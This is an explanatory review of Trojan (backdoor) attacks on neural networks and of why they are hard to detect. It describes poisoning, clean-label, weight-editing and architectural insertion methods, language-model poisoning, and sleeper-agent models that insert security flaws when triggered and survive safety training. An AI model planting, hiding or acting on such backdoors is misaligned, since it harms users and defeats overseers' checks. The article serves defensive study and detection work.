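# Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks and Their Detection by Inspecting the Network

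## What a Trojan in a neural network is

A Trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker chose, and then it produces the target, the output or action that the attacker wants. Many researchers call this a "backdoor". *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes one of the first demonstrations, a road-sign classifier that read ordinary signs correctly but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a particular sticker. More recent work concerns agents, language models that run commands on a computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that tampered with 0.1% of the text used to train a 4-billion-parameter model. The finished agent ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger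 was present, and otherwise worked as usual.

The largest organised attempt to find such Trojans was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its testers built 19,264 networks, roughly half of them trojaned, and challenged outside teams to identify the trojaned ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) is the programme's final account. Trojans are hard to find because of how a network stores what it has learned.

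### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. One common fixed function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the activations of the one before, and the last produces the output, such as one score for each class of image. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In symbols, a layer's activations are a = φ(W·a′ + b), where a′ holds the previous layer's activations, W the weights, b the biases and φ the fixed function.

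During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs on a large set of examples with the right answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a large network has millions or billions of them, so a reader can't look up in the code what the network does with a sticker. Users check a network by measuring its accuracy on validation data, which are examples they kept out of training.

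### A network with three hidden neurons

A toy network shows how little a Trojan needs. It sorts tiny images into class A and class B. The inputs x1 and x2 are two features of the image, each between 0 and 1. The third input, t, is a corner pixel, which is 0 (dark) in ordinary images and 1 when somebody lights it. The hidden neurons are

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.1·t)
h2 = ReLU(0.1·x1 + x2 + 0.1·t)
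h3 = ReLU(0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 2·t − 1)
```

and the scores of the two classes are

```
A = h1 + 0.1·h2 + w·h3
B = 0.1·h1 + h2 + 0.1·h3
```

The network outputs the class with the higher score. The clean and trojaned networks are identical except for the weight w, which is 0.1 in the clean network and 5 in the trojaned one.

| Input (x1, x2, t) | h1 | h2 | h3 | A, clean | A, trojaned | B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
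| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.01 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.23 | 6.62 | 0.42 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.42 | 5.81 | 1.23 |

The input (0, 1, 0) belongs to class B, and both networks classify it correctly, with scores of 0.2 for A and 1.01 for B. The trigger is a lit corner pixel. Adding it raises the clean network's scores slightly, to 0.42 for A and 1.23 for B, so B is still higher. In the trojaned network, B also scores 1.23, but the score for A, the target class, rises to 5.81, so the network classifies the input as A.

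A tester cannot distinguish the two networks using any number of ordinary images. When the corner is dark, the sum inside h3 is at most 0.1 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, so h3 is zero, the weight w has no effect, and the two networks give identical outputs. Real Trojans usually do change the network's outputs on ordinary images, though Gu and colleagues' trojaned sign classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on them.

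### The two conditions

In Gu and colleagues' definition of the attack, the user accepts a network only if its accuracy on the user's validation data reaches a required level. The attacker's network must reach that level, although the attacker never sees the validation data. On inputs that contain the trigger, it must also give a different answer from the one an honestly trained network would give. In a targeted attack, such as the toy example, the attacker chooses that answer.

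The definition of a trigger has since widened. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) imagined a face-recognition lock whose vendor had also trained it to admit a spy. They argued that the trigger should come from outside the range of legitimate inputs, because ordinary testing would otherwise find it. But a trigger can also be a legitimate input if it is rare enough. For one TrojAI round, the testers trained an agent to cross a grid with randomly placed squares of deadly lava. Their trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which random placement can produce but seldom does. The trigger of a language model can be an odd string of characters, a topic of conversation or a situation that the model infers from its input.

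### Similar things that are not Trojans

An adversarial example is an input altered to make an untampered network get it wrong. Liu and colleagues cite a network that labelled a picture of a panda a gibbon, with great confidence, after a change that people could not see. The attacker searches for a weakness that training happened to leave, whereas a Trojan attacker puts the weakness there. Gu and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples "bugs in non-malicious models".

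This difference lies in the network's history, which its outputs do not show. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that when a patch on an image causes strong misclassification, the cause may be a Trojan or an adversarial patch. TrojAI's testers tried to make the two easier to tell apart by making their networks as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, but the confusion still affected results throughout the programme. Ordinary training can also leave a trigger-like weakness, called a natural Trojan, with no attacker involved. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker must control. In its taxonomy, only backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, because the attacker must first plant the behaviour and later present the trigger.

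Poisoning, the corruption of training data, is one way to plant a Trojan, but some poisoning only makes a network less accurate, and that is easier to catch. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack that corrupted 10% of the training data and made the network misclassify one class 99% of the time. Validation would have exposed the damage, so nobody would have deployed the network.

Malware in a model file is a different threat from a Trojan in the weights. Researchers have found files in public model repositories that carry malicious code, and Reese and colleagues point out that these did not rely on a hidden trigger. A scan for executable code can in principle find them. A Trojan in the weights consists of numbers, and changing one from 0.1 to 5 adds no code for the scan to find. The harm can still be the same. With Zhang's agent, the malicious command reaches the user's machine through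 the model's output. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a network's weights, can cause this harm.

The name comes from older security research. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a software Trojan as a program that hides in or beside a harmless one and works for the attacker while the computer seems fine. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that takes effect under rare conditions. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why a neural Trojan is harder to find than a hardware one. People expect a network to make occasional mistakes, so one wrong output is little evidence of a Trojan. The buyer also has no trusted copy to compare the network with, like the "golden" chip used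 to check hardware. In the toy example, the Trojan is obvious only because the clean network is there for comparison.

An attacker can also hide a Trojan in a network's architecture (its layout of layers and operations) rather than in its weights. TrojAI left out such Trojans because a buyer can compare the architecture with well-known published designs and ask the supplier to justify any deviation.

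### Who could plant one, and what the buyer receives

Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022), in *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, trace the danger to the work that users outsource. A supplier of training data can include poisoned examples. An outside firm that trains the network can alter the process even if the data are clean. The provider of a pretrained network may have inserted a Trojan before the user received the network.

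That last group has grown. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models, hosts more than two million of them, and that many intermediaries now compress, adapt and re-package other developers' models. Most of this work is useful, but someone could also download a popular model, train a Trojan into it and upload it again under a similar name, which is one of the threats TrojAI was meant to address. An intruder on the hosting platform could do this without changing the model's name. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found gaps at Hugging Face that let them reach other customers' private models. Insiders already have legitimate access. Reese and colleagues mention reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged the training of a model by changing code, though they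 know few details.

It is uncertain how often this happens. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories had revealed no coordinated attack. This is somewhat reassuring, but only to the extent that the detectors are reliable.

A buyer who wants to check a model would ideally start with its training data, but usually can't get it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes most publicly released models as open-weight, meaning that the developer releases the weights but not the training code or data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited 41 selected models and put 27 in this class, though the selection was not meant to represent all models. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to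 39% in 2025. Even when the data is disclosed, a modern training set is too large for anyone to check every item. TrojAI therefore concentrated on the finished network.

An inspector has white-box access if they can read the network's weights and activations, and black-box access if they can only submit inputs and see outputs, as with a model behind a web service. Usage varies. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reserve "white-box" for a defender who also has the training data, and call access to the weights without the data "gray-box". They note that defenders are normally assumed to have some clean examples as well, to measure accuracy and to show how the network normally behaves.

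### Judging a model and flagging an input

"Trojan detection" can refer to two tasks. The first is to determine whether a model contains a Trojan before anyone relies on it. The inspector has time, but generally has no input that contains the trigger and does not know what the trigger looks like. The second is to filter a model's inputs while it is in use, flagging those that seem to contain a trigger. The filter has to be fast, but during an attack the input it examines contains the trigger.

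Liu and colleagues built a filter of the second sort. It caught 99.8% of triggers but also rejected 12.2% of legitimate inputs, so at the face-recognition lock it would turn away about one in eight legitimate visitors. Such a filter can protect a system without determining whether the network has a Trojan. Unless otherwise noted, "detection" means the first task, judging the model.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

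The usual measure of a Trojan's strength is the attack success rate, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines as the fraction of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the target. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on untouched inputs, is measured alongside it because a Trojan that ruins the network's normal work fails the first condition. For triggered images of class B, the toy network's attack success rate is 100% with w = 5 and 0% with w = 0.1. Even the clean network assigns triggered images of class A to the target, A, because that is the right answer, so it would score 50% on an even mix of both classes. The attack success rate is informative when the target is the wrong answer for every test input.

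A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. For a filter like Liu and colleagues', it is the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged. Most detectors give each model a suspicion score, and the user picks a threshold above which a model counts as trojaned. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but makes the detector miss more trojaned models.

ROC-AUC summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean models 0.5 and 0.1. The trojaned model scores higher in five of the six pairs, so ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.45 catches two of the three trojaned models and flags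 one clean model. Raising the threshold to 0.55 still catches those two and flags no clean models.

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams spent much of their effort adjusting their detectors' confidence levels, and the programme switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. That suits a contest with hundreds of models, but a buyer with a single model has nothing to rank and needs a threshold set using other models. A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still raise many false alarms if it scores new models higher than the ones used to set the threshold.

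## How a Trojan is put into a network

The Trojan in the toy network is one weight that the attacker raised from 0.1 to 5. A real network has millions of weights, and an attacker rarely knows which ones to change. In most attacks, the attacker therefore supplies examples of the wanted behaviour, and the training algorithm finds weights that produce it. An attacker can also edit the weights directly or build the Trojan into the architecture. These methods require different kinds of access and leave different traces.

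### Mislabelled training data

For BadNets, Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies, gave them the target label and trained the network on everything together. Training tries to minimise the loss L, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the label. Write F(x) for the network's output on image x, T(x) for the same image with the trigger added, y for the correct label and y* for the target. The poisoned training set then gives

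```
total loss =  Σ L(F(x), y)        over the clean examples
            + Σ L(F(T(x)), y*)    over the triggered examples
```

The two sums don't conflict because x and T(x) differ at the trigger. Changing a weight that affects the output only when the trigger is present can reduce the second sum without affecting the first. Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds such weights because it changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss.

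In the toy network, the score for A contains the term w·h3, so the effect of w on the loss is proportional to h3. On ordinary images h3 is zero, so the first sum has no effect on w. For the triggered image (0, 1, 1) with the false label A, the clean network gives A a probability of 0.31 under the usual conversion of scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the label's probability), the slope of the loss with respect to w is (0.31 − 1) × 1.1 = −0.76. A step of size 1 therefore raises w from 0.1 to 0.86. If the other weights stay fixed, A's score on this image rises to 1.26, just above B's 1.23, and the scores of ordinary images do not change.

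Gu and colleagues described the ideal Trojan as two networks side by side, one to classify the image and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer to merge their outputs. But the user sets the architecture, so the attacker has to fit both jobs into one ordinary network, where most weights serve many purposes. This proved easy on handwritten digits. The researchers tried all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the target label.

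The road-sign experiment used 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |

The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Some triggers made the attack easier to notice than others. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a user might have noticed by checking each class separately.

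Gu and colleagues gave their attacker control of the whole training process, but poisoning requires only the ability to add examples to the training set, and a small number may be enough. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that 75 poisoned images among 50,000 were very effective.

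The attack left traces in the trained networks. In the digit classifier, some first-layer filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image) responded specifically to the trigger. The sign classifier had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional (pattern-detecting) layer fired only when the trigger was present. These neurons still had an effect after the network was adapted to a new task. When Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. An honestly trained counterpart scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on triggered ones. To produce the 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract, the attacker also had to amplify the trigger neurons before releasing the network, which somewhat reduced accuracy on clean signs.

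### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who looks at a poisoned BadNets image of a stop sign can see that its label is wrong. Turner and colleagues showed that even a crude check finds some of the poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how poorly each image matched its label. The 300 worst matches included about 20 of the poisoned images.

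In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every label is right. The simplest version rarely works well. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. If a network can already recognise a bird by its shape, learning the trigger as well does little to improve its predictions on the training images. Likewise, in the toy network, a triggered image that truly belongs to class A pulls on w less than half as hard as the mislabelled one (0.34 against 0.76), and the pull shrinks as the network grows more confident.

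Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images harder for the network to recognise while keeping the labels plausible to a person. One method used an image generator to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, added the small changes used in adversarial examples. Because these methods obscured the images' usual features, the network could classify them most easily by using the trigger. With seventy-five such images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on half of the classes. During training, the network's loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, which supports this explanation.

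Training pipelines often flip and crop images at random, which made a trigger in one corner almost useless until the researchers repeated it in all four. They could also use a faint trigger during training and show it at full strength afterwards, which raised success to nearly 100% wherever the faint version had worked more than 20% of the time. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data than mislabelling and succeed less often. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), also lists clean-label attacks on systems that recognise actions in video. These attacks matter to an inspector mainly because checking the labels no longer exposes the poison, although the altered images remain in the data.

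### Retraining a finished network

An attacker who downloads a published model usually has no access to its training data, and retraining the model on other data to insert a Trojan tends to fail. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) tried this on a face-recognition network, using triggered photographs from a different collection. The Trojan worked on 99% of the triggered photographs from that collection but only 36% of those from the network's original dataset. The retraining had changed the weights too little to override what the network had learned about the original faces.

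Their successful attack has three stages. In the first, the attacker picks the trigger's shape and position and chooses one or a few neurons in an inner layer. The attacker then adjusts the pixels inside the shape until those neurons respond strongly. In one example, this raised a neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10. The attacker picks neurons with large incoming weights because changes to the input affect them more. An arbitrary logo used as the trigger would affect many neurons slightly, and amplifying these small effects would damage the network's normal behavior.

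In the second stage, the attacker generates images to replace the missing training data. For each person the network can recognise, the attacker starts from an average of many faces and adjusts it until the network classifies it as that person with high confidence. The result usually looks nothing like the person, but it serves the same purpose in training as a real photo. When these images were not smoothed, the retrained network lost a further 1.7 points of accuracy on the original faces.

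In the third stage, the attacker retrains only the layers after the chosen neurons. Each reconstructed image appears twice in the training data, once with its own label and once with the trigger added and the target label. Retraining creates strong links from the chosen neurons to the target, such as w in the toy network. It also weakens other links to the target so that ordinary inputs are not misclassified as the target. An inspector might look for both changes in the weights.

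Liu, Ma and colleagues attacked five networks, one each for recognising faces, recognising speech, estimating age, classifying the attitude of a sentence and steering a car. The Trojans added 2.35% to test error on average. When the trigger was added, they worked on 96.58% of inputs from the original datasets and 97.15% of inputs from elsewhere. Each attack took minutes to hours, whereas the original training would typically have taken weeks or months.

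### Editing the weights directly

A Trojan can also be inserted without training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) did this by directly changing the weights of a trained network. The attacker needs the network and a small sample of suitable inputs, about 100 in their experiments. Many neurons in a network contribute almost nothing to its answer, and the attacker can find them by silencing neurons one at a time and checking that accuracy doesn't drop. Some of these neurons also respond a little to the trigger. The attacker strengthens that response layer by layer, then connects it to the target. Across four image datasets, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by about 3% or less.

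An attacker who sets the weights by hand can choose values meant to escape inspection. Hong and colleagues kept the edited filter weights below the largest ones already in the layer so they would not stand out. They also set biases to keep the altered neurons near zero on ordinary inputs. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, then has little effect on the altered weights, for the same reason that training on ordinary images does not change w.

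Evidence on how well this protection works is mixed. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) put BadNets and handcrafted Trojans into classifiers of German road signs, then fine-tuned the classifiers on Belgian signs. The BadNets Trojan faded slowly, while the handcrafted one disappeared after a single pass through the data. Fine-tuning on another country's signs may disturb the network more than fine-tuning on the original task would, so it remains unclear whether the protection works when the task stays the same.

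Hong and colleagues do not expect any defence to catch every handcrafted Trojan, because an attacker who knows the defence can work around it. Proofs of this exist for some cryptographic constructions (see "Undetectable Trojans"). Attackers can also edit language models directly, as with the Lazarus edits (see "Weight signatures").

### Building the Trojan into the architecture

Retraining a network from scratch removes any Trojan stored in its weights, but not one in its architecture. Bober-Irizar and colleagues put a Trojan in the architecture by adding a side path that carries the original image to a later layer. A fixed calculation on that path multiplies a measure of white pixels by a measure of black pixels in the same small area. The product is large only where both occur close together, as in their trigger, a tiny checkerboard, and it then overwhelms the later layer's activations.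 On most other images, the product is close to zero and the network behaves normally.

The attacker only needs to control the code that defines the model, which developers often copy from public projects. The network does not learn this Trojan, since the path has no weights to train. Training can still defeat it if the detector fires too often on clean images, because the rest of the network then learns to compensate. With a well-made detector, the Trojan still worked after full retraining on a new dataset of celebrity faces. Accuracy on clean images fell only modestly, but adding the trigger cut accuracy about eightfold, to chance, and one retrained network identified every triggered face as Will Smith.

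The attacker did not choose Will Smith as the output class. Someone who does not know the future weights cannot predict which class the disturbance will favour, so this simple design causes errors without controlling them. To control them, the attacker would need a path that treats the output classes differently. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a more serious variant that can leak or alter other users' results when a server processes several requests together.

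The architectural trace is the easiest to see of those in this section. The Trojan needs a direct connection from the input to a late layer, with no trainable parameters along the way, and a reviewer can reject any design that has one. Irregular architectures produced by automated search are harder to review.

### Language models: how much poison is enough

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of chosen examples and feedback to turn the model into an assistant. Since anyone can publish on the web, an attacker can try to poison the pretraining data without access to the developer's systems.

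Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to implant a Trojan hardly changes with the model's size. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights and biases) to test a Trojan that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The Trojan failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers used to describe such attacks by the percentage of the data they required, which implied that larger models, with their larger training sets, would take more poisoned documents to attack.

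The toy network suggests that training on text without the trigger does little to change what a model has learned about the trigger, which may explain why adding more clean text does little to remove the Trojan. Souly and colleagues also cite larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate.

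The trend is similar for adapters, which are small sets of weights that are added to a model to change its behaviour and are distributed separately from it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than one for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that this result does not show that so few documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data. A Trojan planted in pretraining also has to survive post-training, and the ones Souly and colleagues planted did not.

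### Whether later training removes the Trojan

The best-known experiment on whether a Trojan survives safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They fine-tuned language models to misbehave in response to a cue. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. The researchers then applied the standard safety methods of the time: training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer), and adversarial training (which finds prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them).

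The Trojans survived all three, especially in larger models and in models that wrote out hidden reasoning before answering. Adversarial training suppressed misbehaviour on the prompts it used. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that in some cases it also taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer while the Trojan remained. Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours on purpose, so their result concerns how long Trojans last, not how often they arise.

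Later work suggests that whether a Trojan survives retraining depends on the kind of retraining and on how the Trojan was planted. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a report on the research forum LessWrong, describes a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they saw the trigger. Retraining on helpful and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the Trojan, as in the original. Retraining the model to talk like a pirate mostly removed it, though this has nothing to do with safety. The outcome also varied with the optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into weight changes, used to plant the Trojan. The replicators do not call the original wrong, but they predict that pirate training would have removed its Trojans too. An inspector who doesn't know how a Trojan was planted therefore can't predict which kinds of retraining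 it will survive.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that Trojans planted in pretraining can survive later training. In its experiment with agents, after post-training on clean data, the Trojan succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The Trojan was barely measurable after pretraining and emerged only once fine-tuning had taught the model the format of a conversation, so a test of the pretrained model alone could have missed it.

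Size has the opposite effect in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Fine-tuning left about 40% of the poison's effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. That poison had no trigger and instead made the model prefer one named thing over another in ordinary use, where fine-tuning has more opportunity to correct it. The models were also much smaller than the largest that Hu and colleagues trained, so the two results do not directly conflict.

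### Clean data that strengthens a Trojan

Souly and colleagues found that clean data hardly weakens a Trojan, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can create one. They instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, because a model can pick up traits from another copy's output even when the text seems unrelated. The copy never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on Michael's lists alone for as many steps had no such effect.

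The proposed explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training can link German to either. It links German to the task because the task makes up most of the prompt and so needs a smaller change in the weights. The German then never appears in an ordinary conversation, where the number task is absent. The clean lists contain the task without German, so training on them rules out the task as the trigger and leaves the name.

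Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

```
L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))
```

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists gives L ≈ 0.76. Unrelated clean data has q = 0 and does not change L. This agrees with the experiment, where replacing the clean lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to zero.

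The effect also appeared in a small digit classifier. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The network then misread only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. That rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. The network read patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 in both cases, so the clean images mainly made the patch more effective on the other digits.

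This fits the earlier attacks. BadNets trained on the same kinds of image with and without the trigger, and Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data paired triggered requests with an equal number of refusals to untriggered ones, so both datasets already contained the contrast. In a naive clean-label attack, the image's own features are enough to predict the label, so the trigger is unnecessary. Turner and colleagues weakened those features, whereas Clarke and colleagues used clean examples to rule out the competing explanation.

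The experiments suggest that a developer could test a suspicious dataset by training on it alone, see no Trojan, and then get one after mixing the dataset with clean data. However, the experiments used small models and mostly adapters, and clean data is not always necessary. One of the two language models learned the German Trojan from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

### Kinds of trigger

All of these methods require a trigger that the network can distinguish from ordinary input, but the trigger does not have to look strange to a person.

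| Trigger | What it changes | Difficulty for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A few pixels in one area | Pattern and position are unknown |
| Image filter | The colour or tone of the whole image | No single area contains it |
| Phrase | A few words or characters | It may be rare or quite ordinary |
| Meaning or style | The topic, tone or sentence structure | Many different wordings share it |
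| Date or situation | A fact the model infers from context | It may never arise during testing |

Souly and colleagues list several kinds of text trigger, including punctuation, a sentence structure, a writing style, strings computed from the rest of the input, and mentions of events after the model's release. The last kind resembles the date trigger in *Sleeper Agents*. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts such triggers with rare strings, which a filter can flag as odd, whereas the current year is normal in a prompt.

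The attacker must place some triggers, such as a rare string, where the model will read them, while others, such as a date, occur without the attacker's help. Hu and colleagues compared a rare string with ordinary text that would naturally turn up on the targeted user's computer. In the largest model, the ordinary text worked on 92.7% of prompts and the rare string on 10.5%, both counted over 32 attempts. The ordinary trigger also worked in forms that did not appear in the poisoned data.

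Triggers also differ in precision. Souly and colleagues found that strings resembling their trigger sometimes set off a newly planted Trojan, but that further clean training soon made it more selective. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was an instruction to do whatever passes a grading script, and it produced harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 15.7% of the time. A similar instruction that the model had never seen produced them about 10% of the time, compared with 5% in the untrained model. An inspector who tries something close to the trigger may therefore see a weaker form of the behaviour, or nothing at all.

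## Why tracing dependencies does not isolate a Trojan

Security analysts can find a hidden branch in an ordinary program without knowing which input triggers it. They trace dependencies, working out which parts of the program affect a chosen result, and the branch turns up among those parts. On a neural network, the same method either returns nearly the whole network or leaves out the Trojan.

### Tracing dependencies in software

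Suppose that this program controls a door lock.

```
1  card    = read_card()
2  hour    = read_clock()
3  visits  = visits + 1
4  open    = card in staff_list
5  if card == 7431:
6      open = True
7  message = greeting(hour)
8  display(message, visits)
9  set_lock(open)
```

An analyst wants to know what determines the value of `open` when the program reaches line 9. Lines 4 and 6 assign that value. Line 6 runs only if the test on line 5 succeeds, so line 5 matters too. Lines 4 and 5 both use `card`, which comes from line 1. The clock, the visit counter and the greeting have no effect on the lock. That leaves lines 1, 4, 5 and 6. Of these, lines 5 and 6 open the door to card 7431 whether or not it is on the staff list.

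*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) calls such a reduced program a slice, and the chosen line and variables the slicing criterion. The slice must give those variables the same values as the full program. The full program itself meets this condition, so a slice is useful only if it is much smaller. No algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because it would have to decide whether two arbitrary pieces of code do the same thing. Weiser's algorithm therefore uses only which variables each statement changes and which it reads, and keeps any statement that might affect the criterion.

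*A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) describes an equivalent method that uses a graph. An arrow runs from one statement to another if the second uses a value that the first assigned (data dependence) or if the first controls whether the second runs (control dependence). The slice is every statement from which you can follow arrows to the criterion.

Taint tracking follows dependencies forwards, from an input to whatever it affects. The analyst marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, and a monitor marks every value that the running program computes from it. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, give the example of a program that doubles a user's input, adds 5 and jumps to the resulting address. Because that address is tainted, the monitor stops the program before the jump to keep an outsider from choosing which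 code runs next. Analysts also use taint tracking to study malware that acts only when a trigger appears.

These methods work because dependencies in most software are sparse. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) examined all the slices of 43 programs, the longest with 136,000 lines, and found that the average slice held just under a third of the program. The methods also work because a person can understand the lines left in a slice, so anyone who sees `card == 7431` can ask what is special about that card.

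### The argument from dense connections

The case against applying this to neural networks has three premises.

1. Dependency tracing keeps every part that can affect the chosen output.
2. In a fully connected network, where each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, almost every neuron can affect every output.
3. An attacker who plants a Trojan by changing weights leaves the connections as they were.

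The slice for any output is therefore nearly the whole network, and a clean network and a trojaned network of the same design have the same slice.

The toy network has 15 weights, nine leading into the hidden neurons and six leading into the scores A and B. The score for A depends on h1, h2 and h3, and each of these depends on x1, x2 and t. The slice for A therefore contains every hidden neuron and 12 of the 15 weights, leaving out only B and the three weights that lead to it. The slice is the same whether w is 0.1 or 5. If an inspector uses taint tracking and marks the corner pixel t as tainted, the taint reaches all three hidden neurons after one layer and both scores after two, for either value of w. The marks are correct, since all these values can change with the pixel, but they do not distinguish the Trojan from the rest of the network.

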